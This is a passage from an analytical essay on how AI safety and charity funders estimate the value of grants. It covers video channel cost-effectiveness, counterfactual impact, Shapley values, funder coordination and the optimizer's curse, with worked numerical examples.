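Some of these inputs were badly wrong or open to dispute. Miles replied that viewers had spent 46 million minutes on his own channel, not the 32 million Abramovitch had estimated. He estimated another 97 million for his videos on Computerphile, a larger computer science channel. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He calculated that the post had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work, which explains the difference in cost but not in viewing time.

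### One account under different weights

Trazzi, who makes videos and podcasts about AI safety, objected to the scores for his work. Abramovitch had estimated that Trazzi's TikTok account produced 18 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting, but Trazzi had sent him only view counts. Trazzi's full data showed 4.15 million minutes watched over 13 weeks. Abramovitch put the cost for that period at $26,000, which gives about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

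Abramovitch and Trazzi also disagreed about how valuable those minutes were. Abramovitch thought clips from other people's podcasts conveyed a message poorly and gave them a fidelity of 0.1. Trazzi replied that most of the viewing time came from clips several minutes long. The table changes only the weights and keeps the minutes and cost fixed.

| Weights | Audience × fidelity × alignment | Overall quality | Score per dollar |
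|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's | Audience 2, fidelity 0.1 | About 0.1 | 16 |
| Trazzi's, with Abramovitch's fidelity | 3 × 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.23 | 36 |
| Trazzi's revised weights | 3 × 0.45 × 0.75 | 1.0 | 162 |
| Trazzi's first weights | 3 × 0.9 × 0.75 | 2.0 | 323 |

The account does worse than a Super Bowl advertisement on Abramovitch's weights, but ranks with the good channels on Trazzi's revised weights. Most of the difference comes from fidelity, which neither had measured. Trazzi halved his fidelity figure after another reader doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve 0.9 and he noticed that Abramovitch had given Cognitive Revolution, a long-form podcast, only 0.5.

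Neither Trazzi nor Abramovitch was a neutral judge. Trazzi was defending his own work, and Abramovitch had already criticised the Manifund grant that supported it. Abramovitch denied choosing weights to lower the score.

The audience weights also rested on little evidence. Abramovitch gave Miles a weight of 12 and Rational Animations a 4, partly because he had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched and everyone named Miles first. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. But he had met nearly all of the 50 at a venue and a social event in San Francisco, and he acknowledged that this biased the sample. Trazzi added that Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber, so people would think of him first even if other channels now reached equally promising viewers.

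When people complained about the weights, Abramovitch said they should copy his spreadsheet and enter their own, but a funder still has to choose weights before it can rank anything.

### What a minute of viewing is worth

The formula gives the hundredth minute a person watches the same value as the first, but Dickens thought the first mattered far more. Another reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long, in-depth video, even though total viewing time would be 200 million minutes for the introduction and 240 million for the longer video.

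Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but he was fairly confident that he would prefer the hour-long video if it reached 5 or 6 million people. This implies that he valued an average minute of the long video at at least about 60% of a minute of the short one. He considered this close enough to equal for a first attempt.

Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the time watched, which makes a large difference. If a viewing is worth the natural logarithm of one plus the minutes watched, an hour is worth 4.1 and two minutes are worth 1.1. Across all viewings, the short video is then worth almost seven times as much as the long one.

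Advertising prices offer some evidence, from outside grantmaking, of how a video's value depends on its length. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. He also said that short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view than long videos, and that their makers struggle to get viewers to buy anything or join a group. This suggests that value per view rises more slowly than length among full videos, but that very short clips are worth little. However, advertising prices may be a poor guide to who takes up AI safety research.

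Viewing time could also be the wrong measure. One reader compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted videos to prompt thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments. He defended minutes as a proxy, suggesting that people rarely act on a clip of under a minute.

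Trazzi took up that point in a follow-up post, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025). He argued that if action was the goal, the list should be topped by Siliconversations, a channel it had left out. In May 2025 Siliconversations released a video devoted to persuading viewers to email their political representatives, using a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi understood from the people involved that a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views.

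He proposed a different formula:

views × audience quality × fidelity × alignment × successful calls to action per view × neglectedness × originality.

Neglectedness is higher for videos of a kind that the field needs but few people make, and originality is higher for new material than for another version of a familiar idea. Trazzi's example was *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence that Suzy Shepherd wrote herself. He believed it had cost less than $20,000, and it had reached about 500,000 views. He expected it to change a viewer's mind more than the average of five videos about the same well-known forecast.

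Counting actions corrects a weakness in the original method, but because the terms multiply, a video that asks viewers to do nothing scores zero, however much it teaches them. The formula also needs a way to compare an email with a change of career. Trazzi acknowledged that it could be short-sighted, since a video may be the first step in a change that takes years. He preferred to compare channels of the same type, such as podcasts with podcasts.

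Surveys would come closer to measuring changes of belief. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, said it had asked people whether AI threatened human existence, both before and after they saw articles or videos. It reported that, on average, 22% changed their minds and had not changed back when it asked again. The group was assessing its own work, but a funder could ask a grantee to run a similar survey for a small part of a video budget.

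### Large budgets and new channels

Rational Animations came eighth on Abramovitch's list both before and after he applied the weights. Trazzi found this surprising for one of the best-produced channels. Abramovitch replied that it had spent more than all the other channels combined, and that any score per dollar would reflect this. But AI in Context, run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, came near the top even though it spent $126,000 on one video when others were spending $10,000 to $20,000.

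Another grant could still be worthwhile even if the average is low. The $4.4 million includes the cost of building a team and an audience, so another $50,000 might now buy more viewing than the first $50,000 did. Abramovitch said his scores were averages and that funders should probably look at what additional money would do.

Income from sponsors creates the opposite distortion. Subtracting Cognitive Revolution's $500,000 in revenue cuts its cost from $750,000 to $250,000 and triples its score. Another $240,000 in revenue would multiply its score by a further 25, even if its audience stayed the same. But a podcast that nearly covers its own costs may also need a grant least.

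The host of Doom Debates, a channel that scored low, complained that the method judged a new project on its start-up costs and first-year audience, then compared it with much older projects. Abramovitch refused to include expected growth because every creator would argue that their channel was about to grow. He suggested making small grants and giving more to the projects that worked. His approach is reasonable for ranking past work, but whoever makes the first small grant still has to guess which projects will work.

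### Scoring a video that does not exist yet

To apply the method to a proposal, a funder must forecast every number that Abramovitch could look up. The funder must estimate how likely the applicant is to finish the video, how many views it will get, how much of it people will watch and who they will be. Views are the hardest to forecast because a few videos attract most of the audience.

Abramovitch calculated that the YouTube channel of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, got 34 views per dollar, based on about 17 million views and an estimated cost of $500,000. Trazzi pointed out that three videos accounted for some 12 million of those views. The institute's podcast had only about 1 million. If the $500,000 paid only for the podcast, as Trazzi suspected, the correct figure would be 2 views per dollar.

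Suppose an applicant wants $40,000 to make a 30-minute film. The funder expects people to watch a third of it and sets the overall quality at 2, so each view is worth 20 quality-adjusted minutes. These are its guesses about the audience:

| Outcome | Chance | Views | Score per dollar | Contribution to expected views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant never finishes | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small audience | 50% | 20,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
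| Good audience | 25% | 100,000 | 50 | 25,000 |
| The film spreads widely | 5% | 2 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The expected audience is 135,000 views, which gives an expected score of 67.5 per dollar, but the most likely score is 10. About three quarters of the expected value comes from the 5% chance of a very large audience. If that chance were 2%, with the other 3 percentage points moved to the small audience, the expected score would fall to 38. If it were 10%, with the extra 5 points taken from the small audience, the expected score would rise to 117. A funder can't estimate the expected score from the applicant's typical video, because typical videos contribute so little to it.

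A funder can better predict how a channel's next video will do if the channel has a long record. Dickens suggested adjusting a channel's average towards that of similar channels, strongly if it had published one or two videos and only slightly if it had published dozens. When Abramovitch scored AI in Context, the channel was known for one very successful video, and a member of its team told readers to expect the next to do less well. Miles, by contrast, had published enough videos for a funder to make a fair guess about how his next one would do.

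### The Robert Miles grant

Miles already had a track record when he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2019. His own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for Computerphile often passed 100,000. He wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real research field with jobs and hard problems. He also hoped making the videos would push him to study the subject and become a researcher himself.

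The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) included $39,000 for Miles. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the grant, mentioned the view counts but relied mostly on other reasons. He knew of nobody else in the field who had put serious effort into learning to make videos. He liked that Miles treated AI safety as a technical problem, kept it out of political quarrels, and checked with researchers which ideas needed explaining. Habryka also thought that Miles wanted to interest future researchers more than to reach the largest possible audience.

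The 2025 method shows how much depended on that last judgement. To reach 150 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, the $39,000 had to produce 5.85 million quality-adjusted minutes. If viewers watched five minutes of each 15-minute video and the overall quality was 12, Miles needed 97,500 views, or about five videos at his usual audience. At a quality of 2, he would have needed 29 videos. The rating of 12 is based largely on what people said about his influence years later, whereas a manager in 2019 could only guess from who seemed to be watching.

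The Long-Term Future Fund soon gave him another $60,000 to make videos and help AI safety organisations with their communications. Habryka, who recommended the grant in the fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, treated it mainly as a renewal because the work had kept its quality and continued to find an audience.

Managers at the sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, later called the first grant to Miles one of their better ones. They said that other funders had been sceptical of explaining technical ideas outside papers and long blog posts, and that they had made the grant partly to learn whether videos could work. Habryka did not give that reason in April 2019. Other managers may have been thinking of it then, or it may have become clearer once the videos had succeeded.

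### Harry Potter for olympiad medallists

In the same round, Habryka recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give away copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In this long work of fan fiction by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. The copies would be prizes at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The cost was $43 for each of about 650 recipients.

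Habryka considered three questions: how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad competitors were the right readers, and whether the team could carry out the project. He wrote that many leading people in his community, including some of the fund's managers and grantees, had joined after reading the book. He considered the competitors exceptionally able and young enough to change their plans. The team was the weakest part of the case, since he did not know Yagudin and had no strong recommendation for him. He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with people who had run similar projects, and he saw little potential for harm.

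Habryka's evidence about readers is incomplete. He knew many people who had read the book and joined, but hundreds of thousands had read it, and he did not estimate what share of them joined or would have joined anyway.

The grant drew some of the sharpest criticism of the round. One reader, thinking as a donor, argued that it fell far below the standard of evidence expected in effective altruism. For recruiting, the reader said, cheaper books made the case directly, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. The reader also argued that mathematical olympiad winners seemed to be the people least in need of lessons in reasoning. Another reader thought that some recipients would find fan fiction off-putting and think less of the ideas behind it.

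Yagudin replied that the organisers would accept a gift at all in large part because they had read the book themselves, and that they would probably have refused the suggested alternatives. Habryka answered the worry about reputation by pointing out that the book would come with a leaflet for summer programmes and no mention of effective altruism. This reduced the risk but also lengthened the route from the prize to an AI safety career.

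In the engineer's example, a five-year research career was worth $750,000 more than it cost. The $28,000 book grant had to produce $56,000 of value to clear a bar of 2. As a rough estimate, that required only a 7.5% chance of one additional career among all 650 recipients, or about one chance in 8,700 per copy. Odds like that are easy for a supporter to believe, but so is a critic's claim that the book would put off one promising student in 8,700. Following up the recipients would do little to settle the disagreement, because even if the grant exactly met the bar, there would be a 93% chance that nobody changed career because of the book.

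## How much of the result would have happened without the grant?

The estimate for the software engineer's stipend counted only the 10 percentage points that the money added to his chance of a research career, because he might have had one anyway. To estimate that difference, a funder has to guess what an applicant would do if rejected. The applicant might drop the project, start it later, do a smaller version in their spare time, or find someone else to pay for all of it.

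Suppose a funder values a $40,000 research project at 100 units and the next-best use of the money at 60. If nobody would do the work without the grant, the grant adds all 100 units. But if the researcher would otherwise do a version worth 70 units at weekends, the grant adds only 30, and the funder should turn it down.

The last part of a budget can achieve more per pound than the average, or much less. Coefficient Giving supports groups that raise money for effective charities, and one reader of its 2026 plans gave a hypothetical example. With £200,000, a group builds a £10,000 website and spends the rest on advertisements, which bring in £4 for every £1 spent, or £760,000. With £500,000, it can afford a £100,000 website, and each £1 of advertising then brings in £6, or £2.4 million in total. The extra £300,000 raises about £5.50 per pound, compared with £3.80 for the first £200,000. Another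 reader pointed out that a group could look excellent on average while its last 10% of spending did harm.

### When another funder would have paid

Suppose there is a 50% chance that another funder would have paid for the 100-unit project, in full and on the same day. If we ignore the money which that funder saves, the grant is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 units,

which is less than 60, so the first funder should refuse. But the other funder still has its $40,000. If it spends the money on something worth 60 units, the grant is worth

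0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 units,

and the first funder should accept.

In general, let V be the value of the project, p the chance that another funder would have paid for it, and W the value of what that funder does with the money it saves. The grant's counterfactual value is (1 − p)V + pW. The gain from making the grant is that value minus U, the value of the first funder's next-best use of the money. If both funders would spend spare money equally well, W equals U and the gain is (1 − p)(V − U), or 20 units here. A higher p then makes the gain smaller, but it doesn't become a loss as long as the project is better than the alternative. In this example, the first funder should refuse only if the other would spend its savings on something worth less than 20 units.

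*The fungibility question* explains how GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, makes this adjustment. For grants to give children preventive malaria medicine, it put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if GiveWell didn't at 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. It also estimated that if GiveWell paid instead, the money those funders saved would do about 14% as much good as the malaria programme. On these figures alone, a grant keeps 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell's final estimates were further apart, at about 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, because other conditions also differed.

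A reader asked whether GiveWell had evidence for its probabilities or was making them up. A staff member replied that they were necessarily subjective guesses. GiveWell had occasionally checked how often programmes it turned down found money elsewhere, and it hoped to do so more. To estimate the value of freed money, it had studied how a large malaria funder reallocated unused funds.

AI safety funders have less evidence to work with. In 2023, Zhang said he was very confused about the value of Open Philanthropy's last dollar. That value is close to the W in the formula, since Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the most likely alternative funder for many projects. Money saved by a funder with large reserves may sit unspent for years. But if that funder is short of staff, as Hazell says Coefficient Giving was, another grantmaker who takes on a project also saves it some hours of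 investigation.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has modelled funders as a single community that agrees on what every project is worth. In this model, a donor who pays for a project that everyone likes frees other funders' money for the last project on the shared list, so the donor's real effect is to fund that last project. The model fits AI safety badly where funders disagree, because one funder may think another's last project is worthless or harmful.

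The same logic applies to people starting new projects. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual use of its funding* observes that many effective charities get most of their money from a few thoughtful donors. If such a donor pays for a new project, another good charity probably grows a little less.

Projects use people's time as well as money. GiveWell counted the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets at half its value, because the teachers would probably have done something less productive otherwise (*Revisiting leverage*, 2018). A funder of AI safety stipends has less reason to discount the time of a senior researcher who supervises a stipend-holder for two hours a week, because that researcher might otherwise have done valuable research.

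### When the grant only brings the start forward

Often the applicant would have found the money eventually. Suppose another funder would have paid for the 100-unit project three months later. If the project's value builds up evenly until a fixed date four years after the earlier start, the delay would lose three of the 48 months, so the grant adds 6.25 units. If the other funder then spends the money it saved on something worth 60 units, the grant adds 66.25 units in total.

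The 6.25 figure depends heavily on the fixed date. If the results are useful for only one year before they become obsolete, three months are worth 25 units. If a late start would make the project miss a parliamentary vote it has to inform, the three months are worth all 100. But if the results will be just as useful for just as long whenever they arrive, three months are worth almost nothing.

A funder rarely knows which alternative it faces, so it has to weigh several. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

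| Without the grant | Chance | Value added by the project | Value of the other funder's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the work | 40% | 100 | 0 |
| The researcher does a smaller version unpaid | 20% | 30 | 0 |
| Another funder pays three months later | 20% | 6.25 | 60 |
| Another funder pays at once | 20% | 0 | 60 |

The expected value is about 71 units, of which 24 come from the other funder's savings. A funder that left out those savings would calculate a value of 47 and reject the project.

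### Who gets the credit when several funders pay?

GiveWell (2011) imagined a charity that asks 50 million donors for $1 each, on condition that all the others give too. Each donor could then claim to have moved $50 million with $1. GiveWell warned that if donors take such claims literally, a funder can steer them towards its favourite programme by presenting money it would have given anyway as conditional on their gifts.

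Even with only two funders, counterfactual impacts can add up to more or less than the project's value. Suppose a project worth 100 units can start only if Alice and Bob each give $20,000. Without either of them there is no project, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units, and together they claim 200. Now suppose that either could easily have paid the whole $40,000 and that neither has any other use for the money. If one had not given, the other would have funded the whole project, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

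The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the value among the participants so that their shares add up to the total. Each participant's share is the value they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time.

| | Alice's counterfactual impact | Alice adds, if she joins first | Alice adds, if she joins second | Alice's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
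| Both funders needed | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Either funder sufficient | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Bob's figures are the same, so each gets half the credit in both cases.

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that counterfactual impact can also lead funders to worse choices. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of impact, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If each expects the other to join in, each counts the joint project as 15 units and a separate project as 10, so they fund the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, which favors the separate projects. Shapley values also give Alice no reason to wait until Bob has paid and then claim the whole result as hers.

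Shapley values can also correct a misleading cost estimate. If saving a life takes four organisations that each spend $5,000, each can truthfully say that its $5,000 saved a life, but saving another life the same way would cost $20,000. Shapley values credit each organisation with a quarter of a life, so the estimate becomes $20,000 per life.

But using the Shapley value can lead to very bad choices when the other funder has already decided. If Bob has irrevocably paid his $1,000 into the joint project, Alice can complete it and create 15 units or fund her own project and create 10. Her Shapley values are still 7.5 and 10, so following them would lead her to fund her own project and waste Bob's money. A similar problem arises if she has $5,000 and can either save one life that nobody else will save or give to a programme that saves three but has a 99.9% chance of getting its money from another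 donor. If she credits herself with half of the three lives, she picks the programme and almost certainly changes nothing.

The answer also depends on how we count the participants. In a hypothetical example from Sempere, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. If we divide the credit by Shapley value, the charity spends $0.40 per vaccination credited to it when the government counts as one participant, but $2.20 when the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

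A funder that knows what others will do should compare the world with its grant to the world without it. If the others have not decided, the funders can compare joint plans and pick the best without dividing the credit. Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors, are more useful afterwards, for stopping several funders from each claiming full credit for the same success. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the indisputably correct approach where people cooperate, which is too strong if it means a rule for choosing grants.

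### How funders estimate the alternative

Coefficient Giving has made some of its most explicit adjustments for what would have happened anyway when assessing the fundraising groups it supports. If a group persuades someone to give $100 to a good charity, part of the money might have gone there anyway. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, reported that its grantees raised about $430 million in 2023 and 2024, and it valued their counterfactual impact at about $160 million, or 37 cents per dollar raised. The $160 million is measured against what the funder's own last dollar would achieve, so the other 63 cents are not all money that donors would have given anyway.

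According to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026), ten groups chosen through its first open call moved about $14 million in 2025. The average return, adjusted for quality and for what would have happened anyway, was about 5 times the grants' cost. Open Philanthropy noted at the time that applicants had estimated their counterfactual impact in many different ways, and it considered setting shared standards. Coefficient Giving has since begun to commission research on better estimates. Fundraisers can at least ask donors what they would have done with the money, but a funder of alignment research has no such group to ask about the research itself.

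Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund mostly relied on what they knew of other funders. In Zhang's 2023 discussion, one manager predicted that if most grantees applied to Open Philanthropy instead, they would either hear nothing for many months or quickly learn that it had no time to evaluate them and that they should try funders like the Long-Term Future Fund. A manager who worked at both said that Open Philanthropy had no open applications for direct AI safety research at the time, and only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. This is good reason to think that many grantees would not have quickly found other funding, though the managers were also asking for donations in the same discussion.

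Rejected projects sometimes found money elsewhere. In a separate piece about projects that the fund turned down, Zhang said that other grantmakers or private donors had later funded many of his examples. If a manager rejects a harmful project and another funder pays for it, the harm happens anyway. A manager who expects this may do more good by warning the other funder than by rejecting the project.

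For a stipend, the applicant's next-best job matters as much as their next-best funder. One manager described normally paying grantees 70% of what they could earn elsewhere. The fund let people return money if their plans changed, for example if they found a job while studying, and some did. Bergal and colleagues report that in late 2021, when the fund paid 34 grantees about $2.1 million, applicants withdrew from another three approved grants worth $102,000. Such withdrawals are useful evidence because they show some applicants choosing an alternative that a manager could otherwise only guess at.

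### Asking grantees

The simplest way to learn what grantees would have done without a grant is to ask them. Fast Grants, which quickly funded COVID-19 research, asked its recipients. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% of those who replied said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months.

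In the earlier example, a project is worth 100 units and a three-month gain is worth 6.25. Using these answers and ignoring other funders' savings, the average grant adds 0.64 × 100 + 0.32 × 6.25 = 66 units. If a quarter of those who said the work would not have happened were wrong and would have found money three months later, the average falls to 51.

Some exaggeration is likely, because grantees are grateful and may want to apply again. Even an honest grantee may not know what would have happened without the grant, because people who receive one usually stop looking for other money and never find out whether they would have got it. Fast Grants had some evidence beyond the survey, though. Yale's School of Public Health had not provided timely funding for SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test developed there, despite the university's endowment of over $30 billion. The press office of the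 University of California, Berkeley, reported in May 2020 that the National Institutes of Health had approved none of Berkeley researchers' many proposals since the pandemic began.

The same survey suggests that another funder's money might have paid for a different project, because researchers may have to change their work to suit the funder. Of the scientists who replied, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely.

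*The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes surveys from 2020 and 2023 in which Coefficient Giving asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Respondents didn't have to be its grantees, so they had less reason to flatter any one programme. But the surveys would mostly miss people who attended the same programmes and then left the field, as well as those who found a career without any help. Shared credit is a problem here too, because if someone names a book, a course and a stipend as decisive, the funders of all three can claim the whole career.

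Rejected applicants can show what happens without a grant, but funders hear from few of them. When GiveWell (2025) surveyed people about its grant investigations, only 2 of the 32 replies came from organisations it had not funded. An AI safety fund could follow up applicants who narrowly missed its threshold. If 12 of 40 had done roughly the same project within a year, 30% would be a better starting estimate than a manager's intuition of the chance that the next applicant would do their project without a grant. The estimate would still be imprecise, because rejected projects may be slightly less attractive to other funders too, and some applicants may have succeeded only because the fund passed their names on.

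### Waiting for someone else to pay

A funder that expects another funder to pay for a project has a reason to keep quiet and wait. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $40,000 and both value the same project at 100 units. Each also has a second choice, worth 70 units to them and 20 to the other.

| What they do | Total value by Alice's estimate | Total value by Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays for the project and Bob funds his second choice | 120 | 170 |
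| Bob pays for the project and Alice funds her second choice | 170 | 120 |
| They split the project and spend the rest on their second choices | 145 | 145 |
| Both wait, then fund their second choices | 90 | 90 |

When two funders share a favorite project, each does best if the other pays for it, but if both hold out, they get the worst possible result. Manifund (2026) calls this "funder chicken". If neither funder knows the other's plan, waiting and committing look equally good when each commits about 55% of the time. The project then gets nothing about one time in five. Meanwhile, the applicant can spend months hearing that a funder is interested.

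GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes how GiveWell tried to keep Good Ventures' grants from cancelling out individual donors' choices in 2014. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, was about to give more than all the individual donors combined, and it announced its grants before the main giving season. If it had waited until the end of the year and topped up each charity to GiveWell's target, no individual's choice of charity would have changed how much that charity received.

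In a harder case, a donor privately told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise about $6.3 million in total. If it counted the gift toward that amount, it would recommend $1 million less from other donors, and the total would stay at $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing, the total would have reached $7.3 million. GiveWell did not want to punish the donor's honesty, so it set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two totals.

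Splitting can still displace money later, as Reflective Disequilibrium's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out. Suppose a large funder covers half of a charity's shortfall every year, and a small donor gives an extra $10,000. The charity has $10,000 more this year, but if the shortfall carries over, it is $10,000 smaller next year and the large funder gives $5,000 less.

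Coefficient Giving often pays only a share of a fundraising group's budget, to encourage the group to find other donors. A reader said that people took these partial grants as a sign that more money would achieve little. A staff member replied that Coefficient Giving judges these groups on their full projected budgets, so others should not read a partial grant that way. Lightcone Commons divides costs between willing funders by a rule that makes it cheaper for a funder to admit its interest, but a funder can still hide its interest and leave the others to pay.

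Manifund argues that donors should behave more like investors in new companies, who compete to invest early. An early grant can decide whether a project exists, whereas a later one often goes to an organisation that several funders already want to support. Manifund thinks the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than another donation would be today.

Manifund also argues that speed is valuable in itself. It cites a prediction in *AI 2040* that the leading AI company will be three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and concludes that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable. This holds only if the early start still makes a difference when AI research is automated. A project that starts in January instead of April may be no further ahead two years later if it has been short of staff or computing power for most of that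 time. Manifund also has an interest in the argument, since it specialises in quick, early grants.

Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023. The founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that this was the group's first research funding and that it let them start months earlier. That autumn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000. If the Fund would have done so anyway, the regrantors' money mainly let Timaeus start sooner and avoid spending part of the larger grant on its first steps. If the Fund gave the money because of what Timaeus had done since August, the regrantors' money had a much larger effect, because it also helped Timaeus get the second grant.

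## Why are estimates for the chosen grants often too high?

A funder can estimate every proposal fairly, allow for what would have happened without its money, and still find that the grants it made achieve less than it expected. Suppose twenty researchers each ask for $40,000, and every project would actually return 1 times its cost. The errors in the funder's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. On average, the highest of the twenty estimates will be about 2.9. If the funder approves every project with an estimate of at least 2, it will approve about three. It will expect them to return about 2.5 times their cost on average, but they will return only 1 times their cost.

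Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The options that look best tend to be ones the chooser has overestimated, even if the estimates as a whole are unbiased. The effect grows with the number of options. In the example, the highest estimate would average 2.2 among five proposals and 3.5 among a hundred.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero and the estimation errors again have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen option is then worth 0.85 less than its estimate. This disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the chosen option is more often the best one. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave average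 disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) fixed.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the chooser expects too much from decisions that aren't themselves bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the proposal with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But a funder also has to compare that proposal with its minimum standard for funding, and an inflated estimate can lead it to approve a grant that doesn't meet that standard.

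### Correcting an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would expect from a proposal of that kind before evaluating it:

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean,

where w = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors ÷ standard deviation of true values)²).

Suppose the true values of proposals average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, w is 0.5, and the funder should lower an estimate of 3 to 2. The table shows how the correction depends on the size of the errors.

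| Standard deviation of errors | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value of an estimate of 3 | Estimate needed to clear a bar of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 6 |

The software engineer's stipend had an estimated return of 1.7, or 2.1 if he accepted $40,000. With the figures in the middle row, these estimates fall to 1.35 and 1.55, so the $40,000 grant would no longer pass.

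The correction can also change the order of proposals when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 15 well-evidenced projects and 15 speculative ones. Both kinds had the same average quality and the same spread, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative projects. Over 10,000 runs, a chooser who took the highest estimate picked a speculative project 93% of the time and was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative projects saved almost twice as many lives. With corrected estimates, the chooser picked a well-evidenced project 90% of the time and was right in about three quarters of runs.

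A small fund faces a similar choice between a stranger's proposal and a renewal for someone whose work it knows. But the simulation assumed that speculative projects vary no more in true value than the others. If their true values were also four times as spread out, both kinds would get the same weight, and most of the best projects would be speculative.

AI safety funders can't easily fill in the formula, because it requires the spread of true values and the spread of errors, and they observe neither. Relying on judgement doesn't avoid the problem. As titotal points out, replacing a calculation with a gut feeling adds another way for the ranking to be wrong. The Long-Term Future Fund's scores were therefore just as exposed to the curse. Averaging three independent scores, each with an error of 1, would cut the error to 0.58 and raise the weight to 0.75. However, managers' scores are probably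 less independent than that.

A funder can also correct the same estimate twice. If a manager gives the engineer a 10% chance because about one in ten similar applicants succeeded, that figure already includes a prior. GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13, mainly because the evidence that treatment raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse on top of this would be a mistake, but doubts that GiveWell's scrutiny of individual programmes deals with the whole problem.

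### When a few projects are worth far more than the rest

The formula assumes that true values follow a bell curve, which poorly describes a field where a few hits supply most of the value. Suppose that 90 of every 100 proposals are worth nothing and the other ten are worth 10 times their cost. The average is still 1, but the standard deviation is 3. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 3, the formula again moves every estimate halfway towards 1. The correct method is to use each estimate to calculate how likely the proposal is to be one of the ten hits, which gives very different results.

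| Estimate | Value by the bell-curve formula | Chance that the proposal is a hit | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 76% | 7.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 97% | 9.7 |

The formula's results are too high for middling estimates and too low for high ones. A funder using it would turn down a proposal with an estimate of 8 in favour of a grant certain to return 5, even though the proposal is worth 7.6. That is a serious mistake for a funder whose results depend on finding rare, highly successful grants.

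This helps the case for bold grants only if very large errors are rare. AI safety estimates usually multiply several guesses, so a few estimates may be wildly wrong. The estimate for undergraduate research stipends, for instance, fell more than fiftyfold in its last adjustments. Suppose the funder recognises all ten hits, but a blunder makes ten of the 90 worthless proposals look just as good. An apparent hit then has only an even chance of being real and is worth 5 on average. The funder can't tell from the estimate alone which hits are real, so an unusually high estimate is a reason to check the inputs before believing it or halving it.

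### Should funders trust the calculation at all?

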